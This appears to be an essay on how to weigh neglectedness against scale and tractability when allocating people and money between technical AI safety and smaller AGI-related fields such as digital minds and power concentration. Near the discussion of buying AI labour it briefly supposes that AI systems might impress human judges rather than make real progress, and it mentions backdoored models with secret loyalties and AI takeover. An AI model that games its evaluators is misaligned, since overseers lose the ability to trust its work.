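Suppose 600 people work on one problem and 40 on another. If s is the same for both, one more person adds s/600 to the larger field and s/40 to the smaller one, so the person does 15 times as much good in the smaller field. The person would do equal good in either field if s were 15 times as large for the larger field. That could happen because solving its problem is worth 15 times as much, or because solving it is worth five times as much and doubling the effort solves three times as large a share of it.

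The factor of 15 applies only to the next person. Forty recruits would do about 11 times as much good in the smaller field as in the larger one, because later recruits add less. A funder who wants to do the most good would keep adding people to the smaller field until an extra person was worth the same in both. Open Philanthropy's *Exploring Cause Prioritization in the Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2024) describes a paper by Emily Oehlsen that makes equal marginal returns one of its two main principles for choosing causes. With logarithmic returns, marginal returns are equal when each field's size is proportional to its s. Anyone who thinks s is 15 times greater for the problem with the larger field therefore has no reason to change the split of 600 people and 40.

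A 15-fold difference in s is plausible. *ITN 201*, a post on common mistakes in these estimates, discusses a rule of thumb that most problems fall within a 100-fold range of tractability. The reasoning is that a problem ten times less tractable than normal needs ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to make the progress that one doubling normally produces, and few solvable problems seem harder than that. A 15-fold difference falls well within that range, even before considering scale.

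80,000 Hours is similarly cautious. On its scale, two points represent a factor of ten, and it has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when the total scores differ by at least four points, or a factor of 100. A 15-fold gap in people is worth 2.4 points, so if the other factors were equal, 80,000 Hours would consider the two problems' scores close.

Two considerations suggest a lower s for digital minds. Researchers have no reliable test for consciousness in AI, so they can't easily tell which interventions would help. Partly for this reason, *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* rates the work as less tractable than AI safety. Avoiding catastrophe may also be necessary for digital minds to have a good future. But much of the enormous value people attribute to AI safety depends on future digital minds existing and having good lives.

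### Slower and faster diminishing returns

Logarithmic returns are the k = 1 case of a more general rule, in which the value of an extra unit is proportional to s/R^k. The exponent k measures how quickly returns diminish, and at k = 0 they don't diminish. The table shows how much more an extra unit is worth in the smaller field when both fields have the same s.

| k | Fall in marginal value when a field doubles | Advantage with a 15-fold gap | Advantage with a 100-fold gap |
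|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 16% | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 3.9 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 41% | 7.6 | 32 |
| 1 | 50% | 15 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 65% | 58 | 1,000 |

At k = 0.5, the advantage in the example falls from 15 to about 3.9, so the larger problem ties if its s is only about 3.9 times greater. The gaps in money are closer to the 100-fold column.

The last factor in the three-factor formula is 1/R whatever the value of k, so the effect of k has to appear in solvability. At k = 0.5, a 1 percent increase in resources does 3.9 times as much good in the larger field, where it adds six people, as in the smaller field, where it adds less than half a person. Dividing the 15-fold difference in neglectedness by 3.9 gives the smaller field the same 3.9-fold advantage as before. Anyone who treats solvability as equal and multiplies by 15 is therefore implicitly assuming logarithmic returns.

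People also need money to work with. In a reply to *Against neglectedness*, someone from 80,000 Hours suggested measuring a field's effective resources as the square root of its funding times the square root of its staff. Under logarithmic returns, an extra person is still worth 15 times as much in the smaller field. But if k is 0.5 and the larger field has 100 times as much money, an extra person is worth only 2.4 times as much in the smaller field, because people in the larger field have more funding each. An extra dollar is worth 16 times as much there as in the larger field.

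### What is known about k

Grantmakers could estimate k by asking how much they could spend in total if they accepted projects half as good as their current minimum. If the total would be twice what they spend now, k is about 1, and if it would be four times as much, k is about 0.5.

Coefficient Giving has used a k of 0.375 for charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective work in global health, but it generally treats its own grantmaking as closer to logarithmic. *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) explains why returns might differ by type of work. A charity that distributes bednets can spend more by moving to an area with slightly less malaria, while one that researches new treatments may not find enough specialists to hire.

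They illustrate this with hypothetical cost-effectiveness scores. For bednets, the first $10 million scores 1,100 and the next $10 million scores 1,000. For research, the scores are 2,000 and 500. Fitting power-law curves to these scores gives a k of about 0.07 for bednets and 0.68 for research. The scores are invented and describe single organisations, but they reflect what an experienced funder considers realistic.

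Drug development gives a longer record. Scannell, writing for the OECD, reports that the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, then rose slightly. This would fit k = 1 if the resources behind drug research grew a hundredfold in that time, or k = 0.5 if they grew 10,000-fold. Stricter testing could explain part of the fall, in which case k would be lower. The recent rise is partly due to drugs for rare diseases, each of which helps fewer patients, so the number of new drugs is an imperfect measure of the good they do.

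Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argues that data on drug approvals, falling production costs, quality of life and the history of research all support k = 1. His simulations allow for lower values. In one, researchers work in parallel on 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the last. Doubling total effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 reduces the marginal value by a factor of 1.4, so k is about 0.5. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9 and k is about 0.9. Cotton-Barratt suspects that the lower value is an artefact, because real fields usually find new questions as they grow. Dickens (2016) argued that work on existential risk showed no detectable diminishing returns, which would put k near zero.

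For research, a k between 0.5 and 1 seems most reasonable, which makes the advantage in the example about 4 to 15. But most of the evidence comes from fields much larger than 40 people and from outcomes that are easier to count than a reduced risk of a coup. Nobody seems to have measured k for alignment or for any of the smaller AGI problems.

### Objections to the formula

Neglectedness can be counted twice in the formula. Someone might rate digital minds as very tractable because so few people have worked on it that easy projects probably remain. Multiplying that rating by neglectedness counts the easy projects again, which in the example could turn an advantage of 15 into 225. 80,000 Hours reduced this risk when it replaced its qualitative scores for solvability, a change announced in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017). It now defines solvability as the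 share of the problem that doubling resources would solve, which keeps the field's current size out of the solvability estimate.

*Against neglectedness* objects that the cancelling terms add nothing, and that one could just as well multiply and divide by the number of dragons in *Game of Thrones*. This is correct as algebra, but the terms make the estimate easier. People can count a field's staff and have some idea of what twice as many could do, whereas most would struggle to guess directly how much one recruit would reduce the chance of a coup.

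I find another objection harder to dismiss.

A field may be small because informed people decided they could do more elsewhere. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons, such as not caring about future generations. Such reasons may explain why governments spend little on digital minds, but they explain less of the gap within philanthropy, where some of the same donors fund both digital minds and alignment and already care about the long-term future. If those donors had divided their money well, each field's size would already match its s, and the gap would reflect lower value rather than a missed opportunity. But most organisations working on digital minds are only a year or two old, so funders may not have caught up yet.

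Scale and neglectedness also have to describe the same work. *ITN 201* shows how redefining a problem can make a project look better without changing it. Suppose a plan would vaccinate 100 people, and the problem is then redefined to include another 100,000 extremely hard-to-reach people in a war zone. The problem is now about 1,000 times as important and still neglected, but under the rule of thumb about tractability, the penalty for difficulty is at most a factor of 100. The plan therefore looks ten times better even after the largest penalty, although the money still goes to the same 100 people. Estimates for space governance can make this mistake if they include the value of every galaxy humanity might settle. A fairer s would include only the part of that value that people can influence now.

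An extra person can be worth more in one part of a field than the field's average suggests. Suppose 20 of the 600 people in the larger field work on a subfield that accounts for a tenth of its s. An extra person there is worth s/200, three times the average for the whole field. An extra person in the smaller field is still worth s/40, but that is only 5 times as much as in this subfield, compared with 15 times the larger field's average. Fields don't reliably put people where they are most useful. *Against neglectedness* found that only four of 76 listed UK animal charities seemed to focus on factory farming, which most effective altruists consider the most important near-term problem in that area.

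People differ in impact as much as projects do. 80,000 Hours thinks the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median, and its scores for personal fit can change a comparison by a factor of 100. A gifted interpretability researcher could therefore do more good in alignment even if a typical recruit would do more elsewhere. The formula is more useful for deciding which fields to investigate than for choosing between two job offers.

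A donor who has a good estimate of what a project would achieve doesn't need the formula. If a $1 million audit would cut the chance of a coup by one in 100,000, the donor can compare it directly with other uses of the money. 80,000 Hours agrees that direct estimates are sensible when the data exist, as they often do in global health. It developed the formula for work such as political advocacy and original research, where data are usually lacking. A direct estimate also has to allow for other people's work, since the audit adds little if someone else would have done it anyway. *ITN 201* recommends trying both approaches, for example by estimating what a new research group would produce in three years compared with a similar project elsewhere.

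### How many people would be enough

A count of people doesn't show how many a problem needs. After Hilton published the estimate of 400 people working on AI risk, one reader asked whether 80,000 Hours wanted that number to rise to 500 or to 500,000. McAleese replied that a few thousand seemed like the minimum, based on earlier technical projects:

| Project | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 2,000 researchers, plus 3,000 people in manufacturing and logistics |
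| Human Genome Project | 3,000 researchers |
| ITER fusion experiment | 2,000 engineers and scientists, 5,000 people in total |
| CERN's Large Hadron Collider | 3,000 researchers on site, plus 15,000 collaborators |

The figures came from ChatGPT with web search, but their accuracy matters less than the choice of projects. The Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people, while Newton worked out the law of gravitation alone.

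Under logarithmic returns, a target size is another way of stating s. Let R* be a field's target size, at which an extra person is only just worth the cost. When the field has R people, an extra person is worth R*/R times the cost. Technical safety has about 1,000 people now, so if its target is 3,000, the next recruit is worth three times the cost.

Some people have suggested targets for the smaller problems too. Qureshi thought a few hundred people should work on AI tools for reasoning and coordination. If that means 300, and 41 people work on them now, the next recruit is worth about seven times the minimum. For power concentration the factor is ten, because the Coefficient Giving grantmaker hoped for ten times as many people. If these targets are right, an extra person is worth two to three times as much on the smaller problems as in technical safety, a much smaller advantage than you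 would get from headcounts alone.

All three targets are guesses, and McAleese's was a minimum. Another reader thought having too few people on AI safety would be much worse than having too many. If the target were 10,000, an extra person in technical safety would be worth as much as one working on power concentration.

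## When a less-funded problem is not the better choice

The estimates of marginal value so far assume that a field can use one more person or dollar right away, that today's shortage will last, and that the field is small because funders overlooked it. For some of the smaller AGI fields, at least one of these assumptions is probably wrong.

### How much the smaller fields can use

MacAskill calls low absorptive capacity the biggest reason for caution about his own proposal. The smaller areas have few organisations or fellowships to take in newcomers, so they can use far fewer people than AI safety and governance. He expects a period when many people discuss these problems while a few set up organisations or work out which projects are viable. Most others would pursue other careers and switch once the areas are more developed. He compares this to the state of work on AI takeover or biological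 risk in about 2014.

This caution explains why his suggested share of the effective altruism movement for these areas starts at only 15 percent before rising to 30 percent or more. Under his proposal, at least half of the movement would also see these areas as ones they might move into within a few years. The movement also works on global health and farm animals, so these percentages are not directly shares of AI work. But if technical safety kept its 1,000 people and the five smaller problems grew to 15 percent of the combined total, those five problems would have about 175 people, compared with 104 to 135 now.

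80,000 Hours gives similar advice on power concentration. It says that few jobs deal with the risk directly, so most people should keep it in mind rather than work on it, but that working on it is probably the best option for someone well placed to help.

Some organisations in these fields have nevertheless had more good projects or applicants than they could fund. After the first Digital Sentience Consortium round, Longview had about $2.5 million of vetted, unfunded projects that were ready to start, according to a notice copied in Granted AI's *Digital Sentience Fund*. That is almost as much as the central estimate of $3 million for the whole field in 2025. Forethought reported late in 2025 that it had a strong pool of applicants and might have to hire fewer than it wanted. Its baseline budget for 2026 was $4.1 million for about 13 FTEs, and another $1 million would have paid for three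 more.

Both organisations were asking donors for money, so they had a reason to present their prospects favourably. Their figures are specific enough to be believable, but they only show that these fields could have used a few million dollars more, not that anyone could have spent $100 million well.

Training in digital minds is growing from a very low base. *Apply for the Digital Minds Fellowship* advertised a one-week programme in Cambridge in August 2026 for 15 people, and its organisers acknowledged that careers in the field are less clear than in AI safety. A single MATS cohort trains around 100 people over a much longer programme.

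### When the first recruits achieve little

If returns are logarithmic, the first people to join a field add the most value. MacAskill suggests in a footnote that returns might instead increase at first and level off later. For example, testing a model for secret loyalties might require someone who can train models, someone who understands how coups work, and someone with access to an AI company, none of whom would get far alone.

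The table shows an invented field of this kind:

| People in the field | Good done per year | Added by each extra person since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 points | 1 |
| 5 | 8 points | 2 |
| 10 | 33 points | 5 |
| 20 | 73 points | 4 |
| 40 | 113 points | 2 |

From ten people onwards, each doubling adds 40 points, so returns are logarithmic. But the third, fourth and fifth people add only 2 points each. An analyst who applied the usual logarithmic formula to them would estimate about 18 points each, overestimating their value about ninefold.

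Increasing returns can also lead a funder and a job seeker to different choices. Suppose an extra person in an established field adds 3 points. A job seeker who would be the third person in the new field, with nobody else about to join, should choose the established one. But a funder who can pay for eight people at once would take the new field from two people to ten and add 31 points, or almost 4 per person. The new field is the better choice for the funder if they can find eight people.

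Space governance, with one to five core workers, could be in the early part of such a curve. Digital minds and power concentration have probably moved beyond it as fields, but many of their organisations have only one to three people working on the problem, which can be too few for a team to work well.

### Founders, later hires and dollars

A founder counts as one person in a headcount, like any other recruit, but also creates jobs for other people. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start AI safety initiatives, describes talent as the main bottleneck and offers a bounty for referring successful founders. If founders are scarce in AI safety, they are probably at least as scarce in fields with fewer organisations to learn from.

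However, a founder shouldn't get credit for everything the organisation does. Suppose a founder hires five people, and all six do 4 points of good a year. If each of them would have done 3 points elsewhere, the organisation produces 24 points but adds only 6. Five of those 6 points come from giving the other five people better work.

The value of a later hire depends on how much more they would contribute than the next candidate. When an organisation has strong applicants but too little money, as Forethought reported, one more good applicant adds little and funding for one more salary adds a lot. When a funder has money but nobody to lead a project, a capable leader adds more than extra money does. A field can be short of money one year and of leaders the next, so anyone estimating how neglected it is should specify which is scarce.

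Early funding can also have a disproportionately large effect, as it did for Timaeus before its merger with Resolution. But Manifund chose this success to promote in its own fundraising, so it is weak evidence of what the average early grant achieves. Timaeus also works on alignment, so a donor who wants small, neglected projects doesn't have to look outside that field.

### Resources that may arrive later

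The number of people working on a problem now matters less than the total work people will do on it before someone has to deal with it. Suppose technical safety keeps 1,000 people for the next five years and digital minds keeps 45. Technical safety would get 5,000 person-years of work, about 22 times the 225 that digital minds would get. If digital minds instead grew to 400 people after two years, it would get 1,290 person-years, and the ratio would fall to about 4.

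Money for such an expansion may be coming. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

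How quickly donors will spend is unclear. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, puts the charitable assets connected to OpenAI and Anthropic at about $400 billion and thinks spending 10 percent a year is plausible, which would be $40 billion a year for all causes. In the same discussion, the political theorist Rob Reich points out that wealthy people have usually given only 1 to 1.5 percent a year, which would be $4 billion to $6 billion. Donors can also put money into a donor-advised fund, which gives them an immediate tax benefit but has no deadline for giving the money to charities.

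Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, models how much of this wealth could reach AI safety in a strict sense. In the central scenario, annual funding from Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can use only $0.92 billion of that effectively in the first year. About $20 billion accumulates unspent by the end of 2032, and the field cannot use the full annual amount until 2033.

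Chuzeville presents this as a scenario rather than a forecast, and parts of it are already out of date. The model assumes $78 billion from Anthropic's founders, well below the current value of their pledge, so it understates the wave of funding. It also overstates the backlog of unspent money. Its estimate of what the field can use in 2028 is less than Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, although grantees will spread some of that over several years.

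Coefficient Giving is preparing for a wave of donations without knowing its size or timing. It argues that money given now is worth more than money given in two years, because organisations need time to hire, plan and expand. In the smaller fields, the prospect of more money therefore lowers the value of ordinary research that a much larger workforce could soon do, but raises the value of training managers and building organisations that could employ that workforce.

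Money may also buy AI labour. MacAskill expects that once AI can do a particular job, an organisation will be able to buy as much of that labour as it can afford, without a hiring round or any loss of quality as it grows. This would ease a shortage of researchers, but it works best where people can check the results. For example, an AI system can practise finding secret loyalties on models in which researchers have planted them, but nobody can check in the same way whether an AI system is right that a model feels pain. One reader of MacAskill's essay warned that on such philosophical questions, AI systems might find it easier to impress human judges than to make real progress.

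### Where new money would go

More money won't necessarily narrow the gap between alignment and less-funded problems. Project Tailwind offers grants from $200,000 to more than $200 million but, according to Manifund, automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. The suggestions in Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* all aim to reduce such risks. A project to prevent an AI-enabled coup could qualify, but a study of whether chatbots have experiences would be less likely to.

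The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme doesn't focus on any of the five smaller problems, though its work on model safety might help prevent power concentration. The foundation is developing a separate programme on AI's economic effects.

Other new donors could have different priorities. Berger expects well under half of the new money to follow the advice of organisations like Coefficient Giving, partly because the OpenAI Foundation controls about half of it and will make its own decisions. But donors who act independently of existing funders won't necessarily be interested in digital minds or space. Pollard says at least one Anthropic founder plans to donate to a savings programme for American children. Manifund observed that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, most of the large AI safety funders in 2026 had supported the field for years.

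Some new money for AI problems other than alignment also goes to subjects outside the five. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient Giving call worth $10 million to $30 million on how AI will affect health and economic development, including how poorer countries can adapt to lost jobs. Even the lower amount exceeds the central estimate of 2026 funding for either digital minds or power concentration, but the call would barely change the total for either.

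Even a very small share of a large wave of new funding could transform these fields. One percent of $6.84 billion is $68 million, more than the high estimate of $50 million for all five smaller problems combined in 2026. If the other 99 percent went to technical safety, it would get 99 times as much new money, but the smaller fields might already have more than they could use. The funding ratio can therefore stay large long after money has stopped being the main constraint.

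### Problems that are small for good reasons

People may ignore a problem because work on it now would be premature, too hard or harmful. Premature work is the easiest of these to recognise. For example, people may have to completely rewrite detailed rules for dividing distant star systems once they know what spacecraft can do. There is still a good case for starting a project early if delay would close off an option or if later researchers would need its results.

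Work can also come too late. MacAskill estimates that a typical 20-year-old student needs about three years to start making useful contributions to AI safety. He thinks this delay favours some of the other areas, because work on them would still be relevant after the outcome of alignment was settled. He accepts that this work would be less valuable if AGI arrived within about three years.

The reader who warned about AI judgement also doubted that people could solve all these problems without pausing AI development for decades. Protecting AI systems' welfare may depend on understanding consciousness, and the economics of AGI may favour concentrated power whatever anyone does. The reader feared that a new movement would tie people's careers and reputations to proposed solutions, making them less willing to support a pause. Dickens also prefers a pause to more research, but the reader's objection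 implies that recruiting researchers could make the outcome worse.

MacAskill replied that the goal should be to improve the expected outcome, even if nobody solves a problem completely. He thinks the value of extra time rises at most logarithmically. If so, extending an intelligence explosion from six months to a year would be worth at least as much as extending it from one decade to two, and would be much easier.

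The reader answered that the calculation changes if a good future requires solving several problems. Suppose each problem has a 50 percent chance of being solved with no pause, 75 percent after a ten-year pause and 87.5 percent after 20 years. For one problem, the first decade adds 25 percentage points and the second adds 12.5. If four independent problems must all be solved, the chance of success is about 6 percent with no pause, 32 percent after ten years and 59 percent after 20, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first.

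Which argument applies depends on whether partial success has value. An audit that prevents one coup is useful even if nobody understands consciousness, so MacAskill's reply works well for power concentration. It works less well for digital minds, where a confident but mistaken answer could spread to every system a company builds. The lack of a complete solution therefore isn't enough reason to abandon a field, but a funder should ask what a project would achieve if the rest of the field failed.

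Efforts to prevent power concentration could also fail if an intelligence explosion gave one developer exclusive access to vastly superior AI, because everyone else might be unable to restrain it. Hadshar replies in an 80,000 Hours profile that nobody yet knows how strong the forces concentrating power will be, and that most people who hold power have reasons to resist them because they could lose out to a rival.

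She takes the risk of doing harm more seriously. Publicising how a small group could seize power might give such a group ideas, or provoke opposition from people who expect to gain. It could also lead people to try to seize power because they think others are about to. Even a successful safeguard can move the danger elsewhere. For instance, stronger government oversight might stop a company's leaders from taking over but make it easier for officials to do so.

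Hadshar suggests less confrontational language and work that is hard to misuse. Transparency rules and alignment audits are less useful to someone planning a coup than a detailed description of how one might succeed. A grantmaker should therefore not treat a new audit and a published attack plan as equally valuable to the field, even if they cost the same. Hadshar also advises people to choose another problem if they lack good judgement about these risks and have nobody to correct them.

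New recruits can also change a small field's assumptions. Forty recruits would outnumber the existing researchers in a field of 35, though they would hardly affect the culture of a field of 1,000. A researcher working on gradual disempowerment told MacAskill that they would refuse to double the number of people in several of these areas if all the newcomers were inclined towards consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine whether an action is right. Some of the questions concern institutions and collective identity, and a large group that thinks mainly about individual welfare could crowd out other approaches.

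### Very high estimates of takeover risk

Someone who thinks AI takeover is very likely may prefer alignment even if it receives far more funding. Work on preventing human coups only helps if AI systems don't take over first. All else equal, alignment's value relative to coup prevention is proportional to p/(1−p), where p is the chance of AI takeover. Raising p from 10 to 90 percent increases this ratio 81-fold, which would reverse a tenfold advantage for coup prevention.

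### A procedure for a funder

A funder can turn these checks into a comparison between two actual projects:

1. Ask each organisation what it would do with the money and when it could start.
2. Estimate the result, using the value of an extra person in each field only if no direct estimate is possible.
3. Find out whether another funder would pay for the same work.
4. Reduce the estimate for the chance that the work is impossible, premature or harmful, unless the earlier figures already allow for this.
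5. Check whether a larger grant would create a viable team where a small one would not.

Suppose a donor with $1 million is choosing between Forethought and a technical safety group. Forethought's published budgets imply that the money would add 3.1 FTEs there. If the technical group needs $600,000 per researcher, including computing, the money would add 1.7. The remaining inputs are invented. The donor thinks an extra person at Forethought is worth twice as much as one at the technical group. The donor puts the chance that nobody else would fund the expansion at 30 percent for Forethought and 60 percent for the technical group, and halves the estimate for Forethought because its work is less certain to help.

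| After allowing for | Forethought | Technical safety group |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Value per person | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Other funders | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Less certain benefits | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The two grants are almost equal in value, even though technical safety has 28 times as many people as power concentration. If both organisations had the same chance of finding other money, the grant to Forethought would be nearly twice as valuable as the other. The donor should therefore call the other likely funders before spending more time on the headcounts. The donor would also need Forethought's current budget, because its figures are from late 2025.

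### A procedure for a researcher

Someone choosing a career should compare specific openings and ask who would otherwise fill each one. People who would have to work alone should also check whether they could attract colleagues or funding within a year. If not, they can build relevant skills in a larger field and watch for an opening, as MacAskill expects most people to do.

Suppose an interpretability researcher is considering a job at a digital minds organisation. A typical recruit does 1 unit of good in technical safety and 3 units in digital minds. In her present job, she is three times as productive as a typical recruit, so she does 3 units. If she left, a typical recruit would replace her and do 1 unit, so staying adds 2.

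At the digital minds organisation, she expects to do 3 units of work, the same as a typical recruit. The next candidate would do 2, so taking the job adds only 1, and she should stay where she is. But if her experience of studying models' internal workings made her twice as productive as a typical recruit, she would do 6 units and add 4, so she should move. She should also move if the job would otherwise stay empty, because she would then add all 3. Before deciding, she can ask the organisation how strong its other candidates are and try a short project on whether a model's reports about itself match what is happening inside it.
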